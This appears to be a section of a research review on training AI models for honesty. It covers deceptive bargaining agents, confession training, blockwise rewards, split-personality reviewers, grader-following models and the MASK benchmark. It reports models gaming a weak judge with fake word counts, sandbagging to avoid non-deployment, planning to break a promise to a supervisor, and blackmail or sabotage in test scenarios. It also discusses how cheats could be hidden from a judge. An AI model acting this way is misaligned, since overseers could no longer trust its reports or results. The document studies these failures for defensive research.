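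A study of bargaining agents comes closer to answering the question because it included training. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller exchanged messages and price offers for up to six rounds. Each had a private limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. A language model then scored honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being helpful even against one's own interest.

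Five models without special training averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both sides' limits and the other side knew only its own. Their misleading messages didn't earn them a better deal. The less informed side got the larger share, partly because it opened with bolder offers.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B. The only reward was the model's share of the available gain, with no term for honesty or deception, and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. In the setting where only the buyer knew both limits, training the buyer lowered the agreed price by about 45% of the gap between the limits and lowered the buyer's honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm, and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72. With one algorithm, the average price was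 above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading.

The trained buyer's price advantage seems to have depended largely on messages. It nearly vanished when the researchers allowed only offers. The trained seller kept its price advantage without messages but closed very few deals.

This is direct evidence that leaving honesty out of a reward can be enough to reduce it when misleading people is useful. But the evidence comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A language model scored the honesty of the negotiations. A second judge ranked the experiments almost identically, but the only human check was one of the researchers reading 20 negotiations. Bargaining is also an unusual setting, since many people see some bluffing about price as normal. An assistant that learned the same habits and used them on its own user would be a more serious problem.

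### When another signal protects honesty

These cases are not a reason for developers to use fewer reward signals. OpenAI says that its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy before the April changes. If that's right, one signal was counteracting sycophancy that another encouraged. The bargaining model had only one reward, and its honesty fell because nothing in that reward discouraged misleading messages. Miceli-Barone and colleagues point to an earlier bargaining system whose developers added a falsehood detector and a matching reward term to suppress lying.

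User ratings can also help honesty. A person who catches a fabricated reference may press thumbs-down, and the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analyzed favored truthful responses, other things being equal. Discarding approval data to reduce flattery would also discard those corrections.

This reply is right in principle, but OpenAI has given little evidence for it. The company hasn't said what the primary signal measured, so it may have been a reward for honesty, a general reward model that happened to penalize gushing, or something else. It also gave no figures for how well the signal worked. And the protection failed once other changes weakened the signal's influence, a risk developers should worry about with any safeguard that is one of several terms added together.

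The number of training signals therefore matters less than whether one of them penalizes dishonesty strongly enough to outweigh any reward it earns from the others. Developers have to check this balance again whenever they change the mix of signals.

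## Rewarding honesty in a separate part of the output

Developers can reward honesty separately by asking the model for a second text about its answer and scoring that text only for honesty. The answer's own reward stays the same, so they don't have to balance honesty against other rewards. Researchers at OpenAI call the second text a confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare it to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, except that the model keeps any reward it gained by misbehaving.

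### Answer, report and judge

The model first answers the prompt, and a grader scores the answer as usual. A system message then prompts the model to write a two-part report. In the first part, the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, such as the user's instructions and constraints, and explains whether its answer met each one and why. In the second, it lists uncertainties and conflicts, including ambiguities, safety issues and judgment calls. A judge model scores the report for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't lower the answer's reward.

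The judge doesn't need an answer key, so OpenAI could add confessions to all its ordinary reinforcement learning instead of training them only on special honesty tests. Barak and colleagues like this because the computing power used for honesty could then grow with the computing power used for capabilities. They also point out that the same network writes the answer and the confession, so while writing the confession it can draw on its internal activations from the answer, which an outside monitor reading the text can't do. They don't yet know how much this helps.

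### Why admitting to a cheat can pay

The case for confessions depends on the truth being easier to tell than a convincing lie. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick that exploits the grader works 50% of the time, so training will favor the trick. Suppose also that when the model denies cheating, it fools the judge half the time. If it admits cheating, it can show exactly how the trick works, and the judge has only one claim to check. Admitting it therefore earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time.

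The table shows this calculation for a judge that accepts true reports 80% of the time, with 1 point each for a passing answer and an accepted report. The last column shows a different scheme, in which admitting to a cheat cancels the answer's reward.

| Behavior | Answer | Report | Total | Total if admission cancels the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, true report | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
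| Cheat and deny it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cheat and admit it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

If a model loses its reward for an answer by admitting that it cheated, it earns the most reward by cheating and lying about it. Rewarding honesty separately from the answer gives the model an incentive to admit cheating. But cheating still earns more than an honest attempt, so this adds no incentive to stop cheating.

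### A judge that couldn't count

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model against a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it would approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real count was.

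Tricks like this worked on the judge, and as training went on, it got worse at detecting answers that broke the word limits. The accuracy of the confessions only rose, eventually to nearly 100%. In the chef example, the confession listed the objective of describing the new sport as met and the word counts as failed, despite the labels.

A model that failed nearly every task could get a high score on failures by always confessing. This model doesn't seem to have done that, because its confessions were also highly accurate when its answers met the limits. The result is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade an answer can still reward honest reports about it.

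Errors in word counts are easier to confirm than to find, though. Even a poor counter has a decent chance of confirming a report that the first sentence doesn't have 12 words. But a subtle flaw in a statistical analysis might be as hard to confirm as to find.

### Before and after training

For the January post, Barak and colleagues also compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. They used several tests unlike the training tasks, each with its own definition of bad behavior. A separate judge model sorted the confessions into five groups: those that said the bad behavior had made the answer fail an objective, those that mentioned it without calling it a failure, those that expressed uncertainty about whether it had happened, those that left it out, and those that denied it.

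When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name that behavior as the cause of a failed objective and less likely to say that it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, since most of those reports were already correct. This matters because a model that had learned to report bad behavior whether or not it occurred would also have improved in the cases where it had behaved badly.

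The improvement didn't extend to a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model is told that OpenAI won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. The trained model gave fewer full confessions than before training. When the researchers read the reports that counted as misses, they found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

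Barak and colleagues call this an apparent regression, but the missing detail is what makes the behavior sandbagging. A developer who reads "some answers were incorrect" will probably conclude that the model found the questions hard. The detail may be missing because the judge can check whether an answer is wrong more easily than it can check why the model gave it. Rewarding statements that the judge can confirm would then favor reports about what happened over reports about motives. The comparison doesn't test this explanation.

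### Giving each part its own advantage

GRPO normally gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a reward for the report would also reinforce the answer before it. If some cheats are especially easy to confess, the model would learn to prefer those cheats. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a general way to avoid this. They divide the output into blocks, give each block its own reward, and apply the resulting advantage only to the tokens in that block. Leaving out a rule that keeps each step small, the update is

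$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{k} \frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{t \in T_k} A_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $T_k$ is the set of tokens in block $k$ and $A_k$ is that block's advantage. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long solution from swamping a short report.

Pavlenko and colleagues tested the method on stated confidence instead of confessions. The first block of the output contains the solution to a math problem, and its reward $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second contains the model's analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence $q$ that the answer is right, and its reward is $r_2 = -(q-c)^2$, the Brier penalty from RLCR.

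The first block's baseline is simply the group's average reward, because every sample starts from the same prompt. The second block is harder, because each confidence report follows a different solution. Ideally, the baseline would be the average reward for reports that follow that particular solution. The software could estimate this by having the model write many reports after each solution, but that would be slow. Pavlenko and colleagues instead average over the samples in the group whose answers had the same outcome:

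$$A_2^{(i)} = r_2^{(i)} - \operatorname{mean}\{\, r_2^{(j)} : c_j = c_i \,\}$$

They call this an outcome-conditioned baseline. The table shows the advantages it gives four invented samples from an overconfident model, next to those from two simpler methods. None of the three methods divides by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward for confidence | RLCR, one advantage for everything | Confidence block, group average as baseline | Confidence block, conditioned baseline |
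|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.765 | +0.265 | +0.04 |
| Right | 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.685 | +0.185 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.865 | −0.365 | −0.14 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.585 | −0.085 | +0.14 |

Two of the samples had wrong answers, and the last sample's lower confidence was more appropriate. RLCR and the group average both give its confidence report a negative advantage, because reports on right answers scored much better. The conditioned baseline compares it only with the other report on a wrong answer, and so makes the lower confidence more likely. In the two block methods, solutions get an advantage of +0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong, regardless of the confidence reported afterwards.

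A baseline that is too high penalizes every report on a wrong answer by the same amount. Over many samples these penalties cancel out, so the model doesn't learn the wrong thing from the negative advantages, but the high baseline makes training noisier. The researchers checked this on 100 math problems by having a model write 32 confidence reports after each fixed solution. The conditioned baseline gave advantages closest to those calculated from these reports.

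### Results against RLCR

Pavlenko and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models on 25,000 math problems. MATH-500 resembles the training problems, GSM8K is easier, and the AIME problems are much harder. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Model | Test | RLCR | Blocks, group average | Blocks, conditioned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Instruct | MATH-500 | 68.7%, 0.059 | 66.4%, 0.069 | 67.9%, 0.030 |
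| 7B Base | MATH-500 | 75.0%, 0.043 | 72.7%, 0.020 | 75.1%, 0.032 |
| 7B Base | GSM8K | 88.9%, 0.037 | 87.8%, 0.030 | 89.7%, 0.039 |
| 7B Base | AIME | 9.4%, 0.092 | 8.2%, 0.094 | 9.5%, 0.126 |
| 7B Instruct | MATH-500 | 78.6%, 0.031 | 76.6%, 0.032 | 77.3%, 0.040 |
| 7B Instruct | GSM8K | 89.8%, 0.032 | 82.4%, 0.125 | 89.1%, 0.032 |
| 7B Instruct | AIME | 11.9%, 0.132 | 12.1%, 0.094 | 12.9%, 0.096 |

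With the conditioned baseline, accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of RLCR's, and neither method was consistently better calibrated. The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice of method. The conditioned version was more accurate than the group-average version in every row, and it didn't fail on GSM8K with the 7B Instruct model, as the group-average version did.

Matching RLCR's results is still useful because RLCR depends on the Brier penalty. When Pavlenko and colleagues replaced that penalty with log loss, the model often collapsed into refusals and near-zero confidence, as earlier studies had found. Log loss worked with separate blocks because a wrong answer can't earn any of the confidence reward, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. Training with log loss was slower, reaching 69.7% on MATH-500 after 512 steps, compared with 75.1% for the Brier penalty, but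 it reached 76.7% after 1,024.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* and found a clearer improvement over RLCR. They trained Qwen3-8B with separate advantages for the solution and the confidence. Averaged over five math tests, accuracy was 60.8% and calibration error was 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.258.

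They explain this with a proof that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. If a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right, the update that most improves accuracy also raises confidence that is already too high. The proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, so it leaves out the fact that a more accurate model is less overconfident at the same stated confidence. It also covers only the direction of a single update, so it doesn't contradict the result that an accurate, honest model gets the highest RLCR reward.

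Their confidence reward is also flawed. It isn't a proper scoring rule, so a model can score best by stating a confidence that differs from its actual chance of being right. The reward penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the group's accuracy with whether this answer was right. Suppose the model gets 60% of its attempts right, can't tell which ones, and the two parts of the target count equally. The target is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, and the model does best by always stating 0.8, although its chance of being right is only 0.6. The measured calibration was good anyway.

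The two studies used different models, data and confidence rewards, which may explain why one found an improvement and the other found no clear difference. Neither study found that separating the rewards reduced accuracy much.

This technique suits confessions less well than it suits confidence. Computing the conditioned baseline requires knowing the outcome of the first block. For a math problem, the answer key provides it. For a confession, the relevant outcome is whether the model cheated, which the developer hopes to learn from the confession itself. Grouping samples by whether they passed the task grader would put successful cheating in the same group as good solutions.

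The baseline also needs several samples with each outcome. If only one answer in a group is wrong, its confidence report is compared only with itself and gets an advantage of zero. Pavlenko and colleagues used groups of 32, which makes this less common, but it can still happen on very easy or very hard problems.

### Shared weights

Separate advantages control which tokens each reward reinforces, but the same weights produce both parts of the output. An update that makes an honest report more likely can therefore also change later answers. Training the model to admit mistakes could make it more candid in general. It could also make its answers worse, or lead it to treat cheating and then confessing as a normal way to work.

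The accuracy results suggest that the side effects can be small. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a model trained on correctness alone reached 60.4% accuracy, or 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so training the confidence separately did not visibly reduce accuracy. But a confidence report is much simpler than a confession, and accuracy on math problems is weak evidence about honesty.

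Some evidence suggests that training models to report honestly on one matter makes their reports on others more honest. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that models trained to admit simple errors also became more willing to reveal hidden objectives. Those objectives were given in the prompt, so the result may not hold for objectives that a model learned in training. The method also works only if the model can put its objective into words. A model that reports its hidden objectives more honestly doesn't necessarily give more honest answers.

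*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers. The software then switches it on and inserts a request for a review, which ends in a pass or a fail. The main model never sees the review. Because training the adapter can't change the main answers, a developer could make the reporter as suspicious as they like.

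They trained the adapter on tasks designed to bring out misbehavior such as sycophancy and made-up statistics. The adapter learned to copy reviews written by another language model, which had access to the target model's responses with and without a biasing instruction. They tested the adapter on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks of a reward model and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that gave countries' populations in parentheses.

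| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged (%) | Clean answers passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, reading the same answers | 46.1 | 98.3 |
| Adapter, on while rereading the answer | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Adapter, off until the review begins | 78.0 | 91.5 |

The ordinary model caught nearly half of the biased answers from the text alone. The adapter caught almost all of them, and its reviews often described the invented quirks, which weren't in its training examples. This supports the idea that a model can report things about its answers that an outsider can't see.

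The reviewer in the last row works from exactly the activations that the main model produced while answering, yet it did worse than the best version, which rereads the answer with altered weights. Part of the best version's success may therefore come from recognizing the quirks again instead of recalling why the model wrote what it did. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported results for the best of two to four wordings of the request.

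Switching the adapter off protects the main answer from harm that honesty training could cause, but also prevents any improvement the training might bring.

### Cheats that the judge would miss

The model has less incentive to confess when its cheating is harder to detect. Let $d$ be the chance that the judge accepts a false denial, and $v$ the chance that it accepts a true admission. Confessing has the higher expected reward when $v > d$. In the programming example, $d$ was 0.5. Suppose instead that the model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would accept a denial 99% of the time. Because the tampering is complicated to explain, the judge would accept a true admission only 90% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.99 for denying and 0.90 for confessing.

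The model can hide the tampering without telling an outright lie, by admitting only to a few minor faults that the judge can easily confirm. GRPO makes the problem worse if the model never happens to confess. If all eight reports in a group leave out the tampering and the judge gives them all full marks, their rewards are equal, so GRPO doesn't push the model towards confessing.

A developer could add a bonus $B$ to the reward for admitting to something serious. Confessing then has the higher expected reward when $v(1+B) > d$. In the tampering example, a bonus of a little over 0.1 is enough. But if the judge understands only one true explanation in five, the bonus has to be almost 4. With a bonus that large, a model that did nothing wrong could get more reward by inventing an offense. If the judge believed the invention one time in four, the model would earn 1.25 on average, while an accurate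 report of good behavior could earn at most 1.

Developers could also plant cheats, so that the judge can recognize a full confession. Honesty about planted cheats may not carry over to other cheats, particularly if the model can tell them apart. A reward-seeking model, which chooses its behavior based on what it believes its grader rewards, might confess only where it expects the judge to know the truth.

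Barak and colleagues claim that honesty is "the path of least resistance", not that their judge can't be fooled. They expect honesty to be easiest for the most blatant and deliberate misbehavior. The word-count experiment supports that part of the claim, but it doesn't show what happens when the model can hide a cheat more easily than it can explain one.

### Mistakes, omissions and false confessions

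A model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't know it made. Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. If a model believes that Galle found Neptune in 1864 rather than 1846, it will report that its answer was accurate, which is honest but false. A judge who knew the right date might mark the report down even though the model had hidden nothing. The judge can't read the model's beliefs, so in practice the reward is for accurate statements about the answer.

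Confessions also depend on what the developer asks about. A model that praises a weak business plan might report that it followed every instruction and kept a friendly tone. If candor isn't among the objectives it considers, the report can be accurate and still leave out the flattery. Barak and colleagues expect chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, to be better at revealing problems nobody thought to ask about. They see confessions as a complement that could still work if future models' reasoning became unreadable.

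A preliminary comparison supports monitoring both a model's confession and its reasoning. The researchers gave an automated monitor the confession, either in place of the reasoning or along with it. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which confessions aren't designed to report.

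Some confessions are false. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that nobody had trained them to have, including self-promotion and making up citations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to each trait on 17.5% to 20% of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of those admissions may be true, since ordinary language models make up citations, but the gap between models suggests that some admit to things more readily than others.

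*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives a clearer example. Its researchers tested 14 models with planted quirks by asking them about their behavior, and how often they confessed varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model, trained on a harmless teacher's outputs, also confessed, describing specific, sinister-sounding goals about maximizing engagement and data that nobody had planted. The details depended largely on the question.

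These models hadn't gone through OpenAI's confession training, and in OpenAI's own comparison the model made few false admissions when it had behaved well. The cases are still a reason to treat a confession as a lead to investigate, because even a detailed confession can be inaccurate.

### What happens to the answer

Even if the model's confession is perfect, its answer can be as dishonest as before. If the reward for the business-plan answer still favors flattery, training will still make the model flatter the user, and the model will admit this in its confession. The user will see only the praise unless the software also shows them the confession.

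Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehavior after the fact instead of preventing it, and say they also want to work on the main answers. A developer could use a report to withhold an answer, warn the user or have the model try again. These steps are easier to apply to a chatbot's draft than to an agent's completed actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

The reports could also help developers fix the training signal. If many confessions describe the same trick, engineers can repair the test it exploits, so that the trick no longer earns reward in later training. That would reduce cheating without lowering the reward for answers a model has already confessed to. Subtracting points from those answers would be quicker, but the model would then again earn more reward by not confessing.

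## Testing whether a model is honest or follows its grader

A model whose honesty score rises during training may have learned to tell the truth or to say whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards exactly the honest answers, both kinds of model write the same things and get the same score. They behave differently when the grader makes mistakes, rewards something else or is absent. To find out which kind of model they have, developers need evidence from outside the training signal.

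### When rewarding truth produces honesty

Friedl and colleagues analyze this problem with diagrams that show which facts influence which, what information the model has, and what its reward depends on. In their main example, a model reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but the report doesn't mention sunshine, so sunshine is "latent" for them and they can't base a reward directly on it. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for training a capable model to answer honestly, even about latent facts.

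Let $Y$ be the fact in question, $I$ the information the model has, and $P_M$ the model's own probabilities. The honest answer is the $y$ with the highest $P_M(Y=y \mid I)$.

An honest answer can be false because the person giving it lacks information or misunderstands the situation. The paper illustrates both cases with soccer referees. One referee trusts linesmen who are 99% accurate, and honestly makes a wrong call when they make a mistake. Another has perfect linesmen but thinks they have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct report.

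A model with neither problem is truthful whenever it is honest. The proof uses Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent performing well under every change to its environment must have learned how that environment works. As the agent's performance approaches the best possible, its probabilities approach the correct ones. If the agent has enough information to determine the answer, it eventually gives the true answer a probability above 50%, so its best guess is right.

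A reward that depends on the truth favors honesty even when the model doesn't know the answer. If a true answer scores 1 point and a false one scores 0, the model's expected reward for answering $y$ is $P_M(Y=y \mid I)$, which is highest for its best guess.

### When the grader's verdict replaces the truth

In practice, the reward depends on an evaluator's verdict, $E$, so the expected reward for answering $y$ becomes $P_M(E=y \mid I)$, the chance that the evaluator will pick the same answer.

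Random mistakes by the evaluator needn't do much harm. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a program has a bug, and the evaluator misjudges one program in five at random. The answer "buggy" then matches the verdict 77% of the time, so the honest answer still scores higher on average. But suppose the evaluator never flags a correct program and misses this kind of bug nine times in ten. Now "correct" matches the verdict 90.5% of the time, so the model scores higher on average by saying something it believes is false.

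Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes like this during training, and the model can predict them, every fully capable model is dishonest. They call such a model an evaluation simulator, because it answers as the evaluator would. Their impossibility result covers the more hopeful case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training:

1. Throughout training, the evaluator's verdict agrees with the best guess about the truth. An honest model and an evaluation simulator therefore both get the maximum reward.
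2. In some situation outside training, the evaluator makes mistakes that a capable model can predict. There, the two models give different answers.
3. The training method has no preference between models that do equally well in training.
4. The method may therefore produce the evaluation simulator, so it can't guarantee an honest model.

This shows that a dishonest model is possible, but not that it is likely. The second step is easier to accept than the third, since every human or automatic grader is fallible somewhere. The conclusion depends mostly on the third step, and real training methods do favor some solutions over others. The proof doesn't establish whether they favor the honest model or the one that follows its grader. A developer might also break the tie with something besides the model's answers, such as feedback based on the model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest.

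The framework is also limited to questions about the value of a single fact, and it assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same facts. The theorems about fully capable models also assume that an answer affects nothing except the reward, though the impossibility result does not. Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to pure predictors such as Scientist AI as well as to agents.

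A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports while someone is scoring them, but a deployed model usually gets no reward for an honest answer. Developers therefore still need the model to stay honest when nobody is scoring it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, looked for this problem in a real training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about the grader changes its behavior.

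Models can recognize a test when the prompt states the grader's preference. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Instead of stating the preference in the prompt, the researchers changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. These documents described what various people and systems prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no behavior to copy.

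Teaching a model only about the grader didn't work, because the model could infer that users or developers wanted the same thing. So the researchers made two copies of each model and taught them opposite conflicts. In one copy, the grader prefers a feature $f$, such as a certain style of Python code, and another party prefers the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences are swapped. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies produce $f$, the measured gap is

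$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive to changes in a rate near 0% or 100%.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version slightly favoring the grader. The researchers attribute this error to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the error shrank as they trained it on more varied data.

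The researchers then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more and more as the run went on. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

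### The broken promise

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to complete a coding task that required a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

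The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition. The last column contains the results of the formula above for those rates.

| Checkpoint | Believes graders reward completion (%) | Believes graders reward honesty (%) | Gap $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint seems to have followed the grader both times. In the condition that produced the 9%, the documents said that leadership wanted the task finished, so the model was keeping its promises against its developer's stated wishes. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the checkpoint was fairly honest.

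Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed graders reward completion. Only the opposite belief changed its behavior much. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the model recalled that leadership objects to broken commitments, reasoned that its work is usually graded on passing tests, and planned to make the promise and then use the tool anyway. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

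The same copies took a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. Again, beliefs about the grader changed the early checkpoint's behavior only slightly and the late checkpoint's much more.

Another experiment suggests that learning to cheat can produce this sensitivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. For one feature of coding style, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

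### How far to trust the o3 result

The honesty result is strong evidence that this late checkpoint's promise-keeping depended on what it thought graders wanted. The 78-point difference is far too large to be sampling noise. The researchers trained only one copy per condition, but when they repeated a coding-style setting five times on a smaller model, the results stayed within 4 to 6 points. This spread probably understates the true variation because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

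If a later checkpoint were just better at absorbing documents, we would expect it to react more strongly to documents about users and leadership too, but in the coding-style tests it mostly didn't. The honesty tests lack this control because they only set the grader against leadership.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run of a single model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the 87% isn't a measurement of the released o3. Fine-tuning on the documents may have had unintended effects on the models. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, perhaps because honesty came up so often in all of them.

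Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they had to adjust the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If a developer tries the method on a new model and finds no gap, the model may be indifferent to its grader, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. More capable future models might also notice that someone has planted a belief and hide their reaction.

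### Training on the test

When a test exposes bad behavior, the natural response is to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put Claude in fictional situations where it has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 used the unethical way 22% of the time on average.

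The researchers generated similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in them. They also tried examples in which the model explained its ethical reasons. In a different dataset, which contained no such scenarios, a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice.

| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehavior on the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
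| Scenarios like the tests, good behavior | 30 | 15 |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The models in the last two rows look equally good on these tests, but they differed on a separate automated audit that covers a much wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehavior on the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score, with a small fraction of the data. A high rate of misbehavior on the original tests would have warned the developers of a broader problem, but the test-like training lowered that rate while leaving most of the problem in place.

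The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehavior on the tests went back up to 19%.

Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

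The tests measured blackmail and sabotage rather than honesty, and most of the experiments used fine-tuning on examples instead of rewards. Honesty training is probably vulnerable to the same problem, but the study doesn't show this directly. It also doesn't show whether the narrowly trained model had learned what a grader would reward in those scenarios or just a narrow habit. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

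### Measuring lies instead of errors

The MASK benchmark checks whether a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure, for example when it has to write a press statement. To establish what the model believes about a fact, Ren and colleagues ask about it neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions to check that the belief is consistent. A judge model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

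Among models tested in early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

The best honesty scores are now much higher, at about 96% on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard as of October 2026. That leaves little room to tell the top models apart. Many other models on the list scored below 60%, including o3-mini and several DeepSeek models.

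These scores can make a model look more honest than it is, because they count everything except lies as honest. Scale Labs reports that between 25% and 35% of responses are evasive or come from models with no clear belief. Suppose a model tells the truth in 35 scenarios out of 100, lies in 35 and evades in 30. Its honesty score is 65%, although half of its definite answers were lies. Some evaluators therefore also report a normalized score, which leaves out cases where the model has no identifiable belief. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a normalized score of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for the other models it compared.

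A model can also avoid lying because it is broken. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained models to stop deceiving and tested them on MASK questions. One version of the reasoning model QwQ had a low lie rate, but nearly a third of its reasoning under pressure never finished, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had made up. A second model rechecked 210 of the judge's labels and agreed with 89.5% of them. The researchers concluded that a few points of any lie rate are noise.

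### A procedure for judging a trained model

No single test separates an honest model from one that follows its grader, but a developer can combine several whose weaknesses differ.

1. Measure honesty apart from accuracy, before and after training. Report the shares of honest answers, lies, evasions, missing beliefs and broken replies, instead of one score. MASK deliberately leaves out lies of omission, so a model can pass by saying true things and hiding the important one. It also takes the model's neutral answer as its belief. A model that believes Galle found Neptune in 1864 but always writes 1846 to please graders would give the same answer both times and count as honest.

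2. Report each objective separately, using graders that played no part in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows why. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often went along with instructions to assert something it knew was false if it judged the harm to be low. Yet its net score on factual questions was ahead of every earlier Claude model except Mythos 5, which was within the margin of error. An average of the two scores could have hidden the decline. Separate scores still inherit the faults of each grader, as the disagreements between factuality checkers show.

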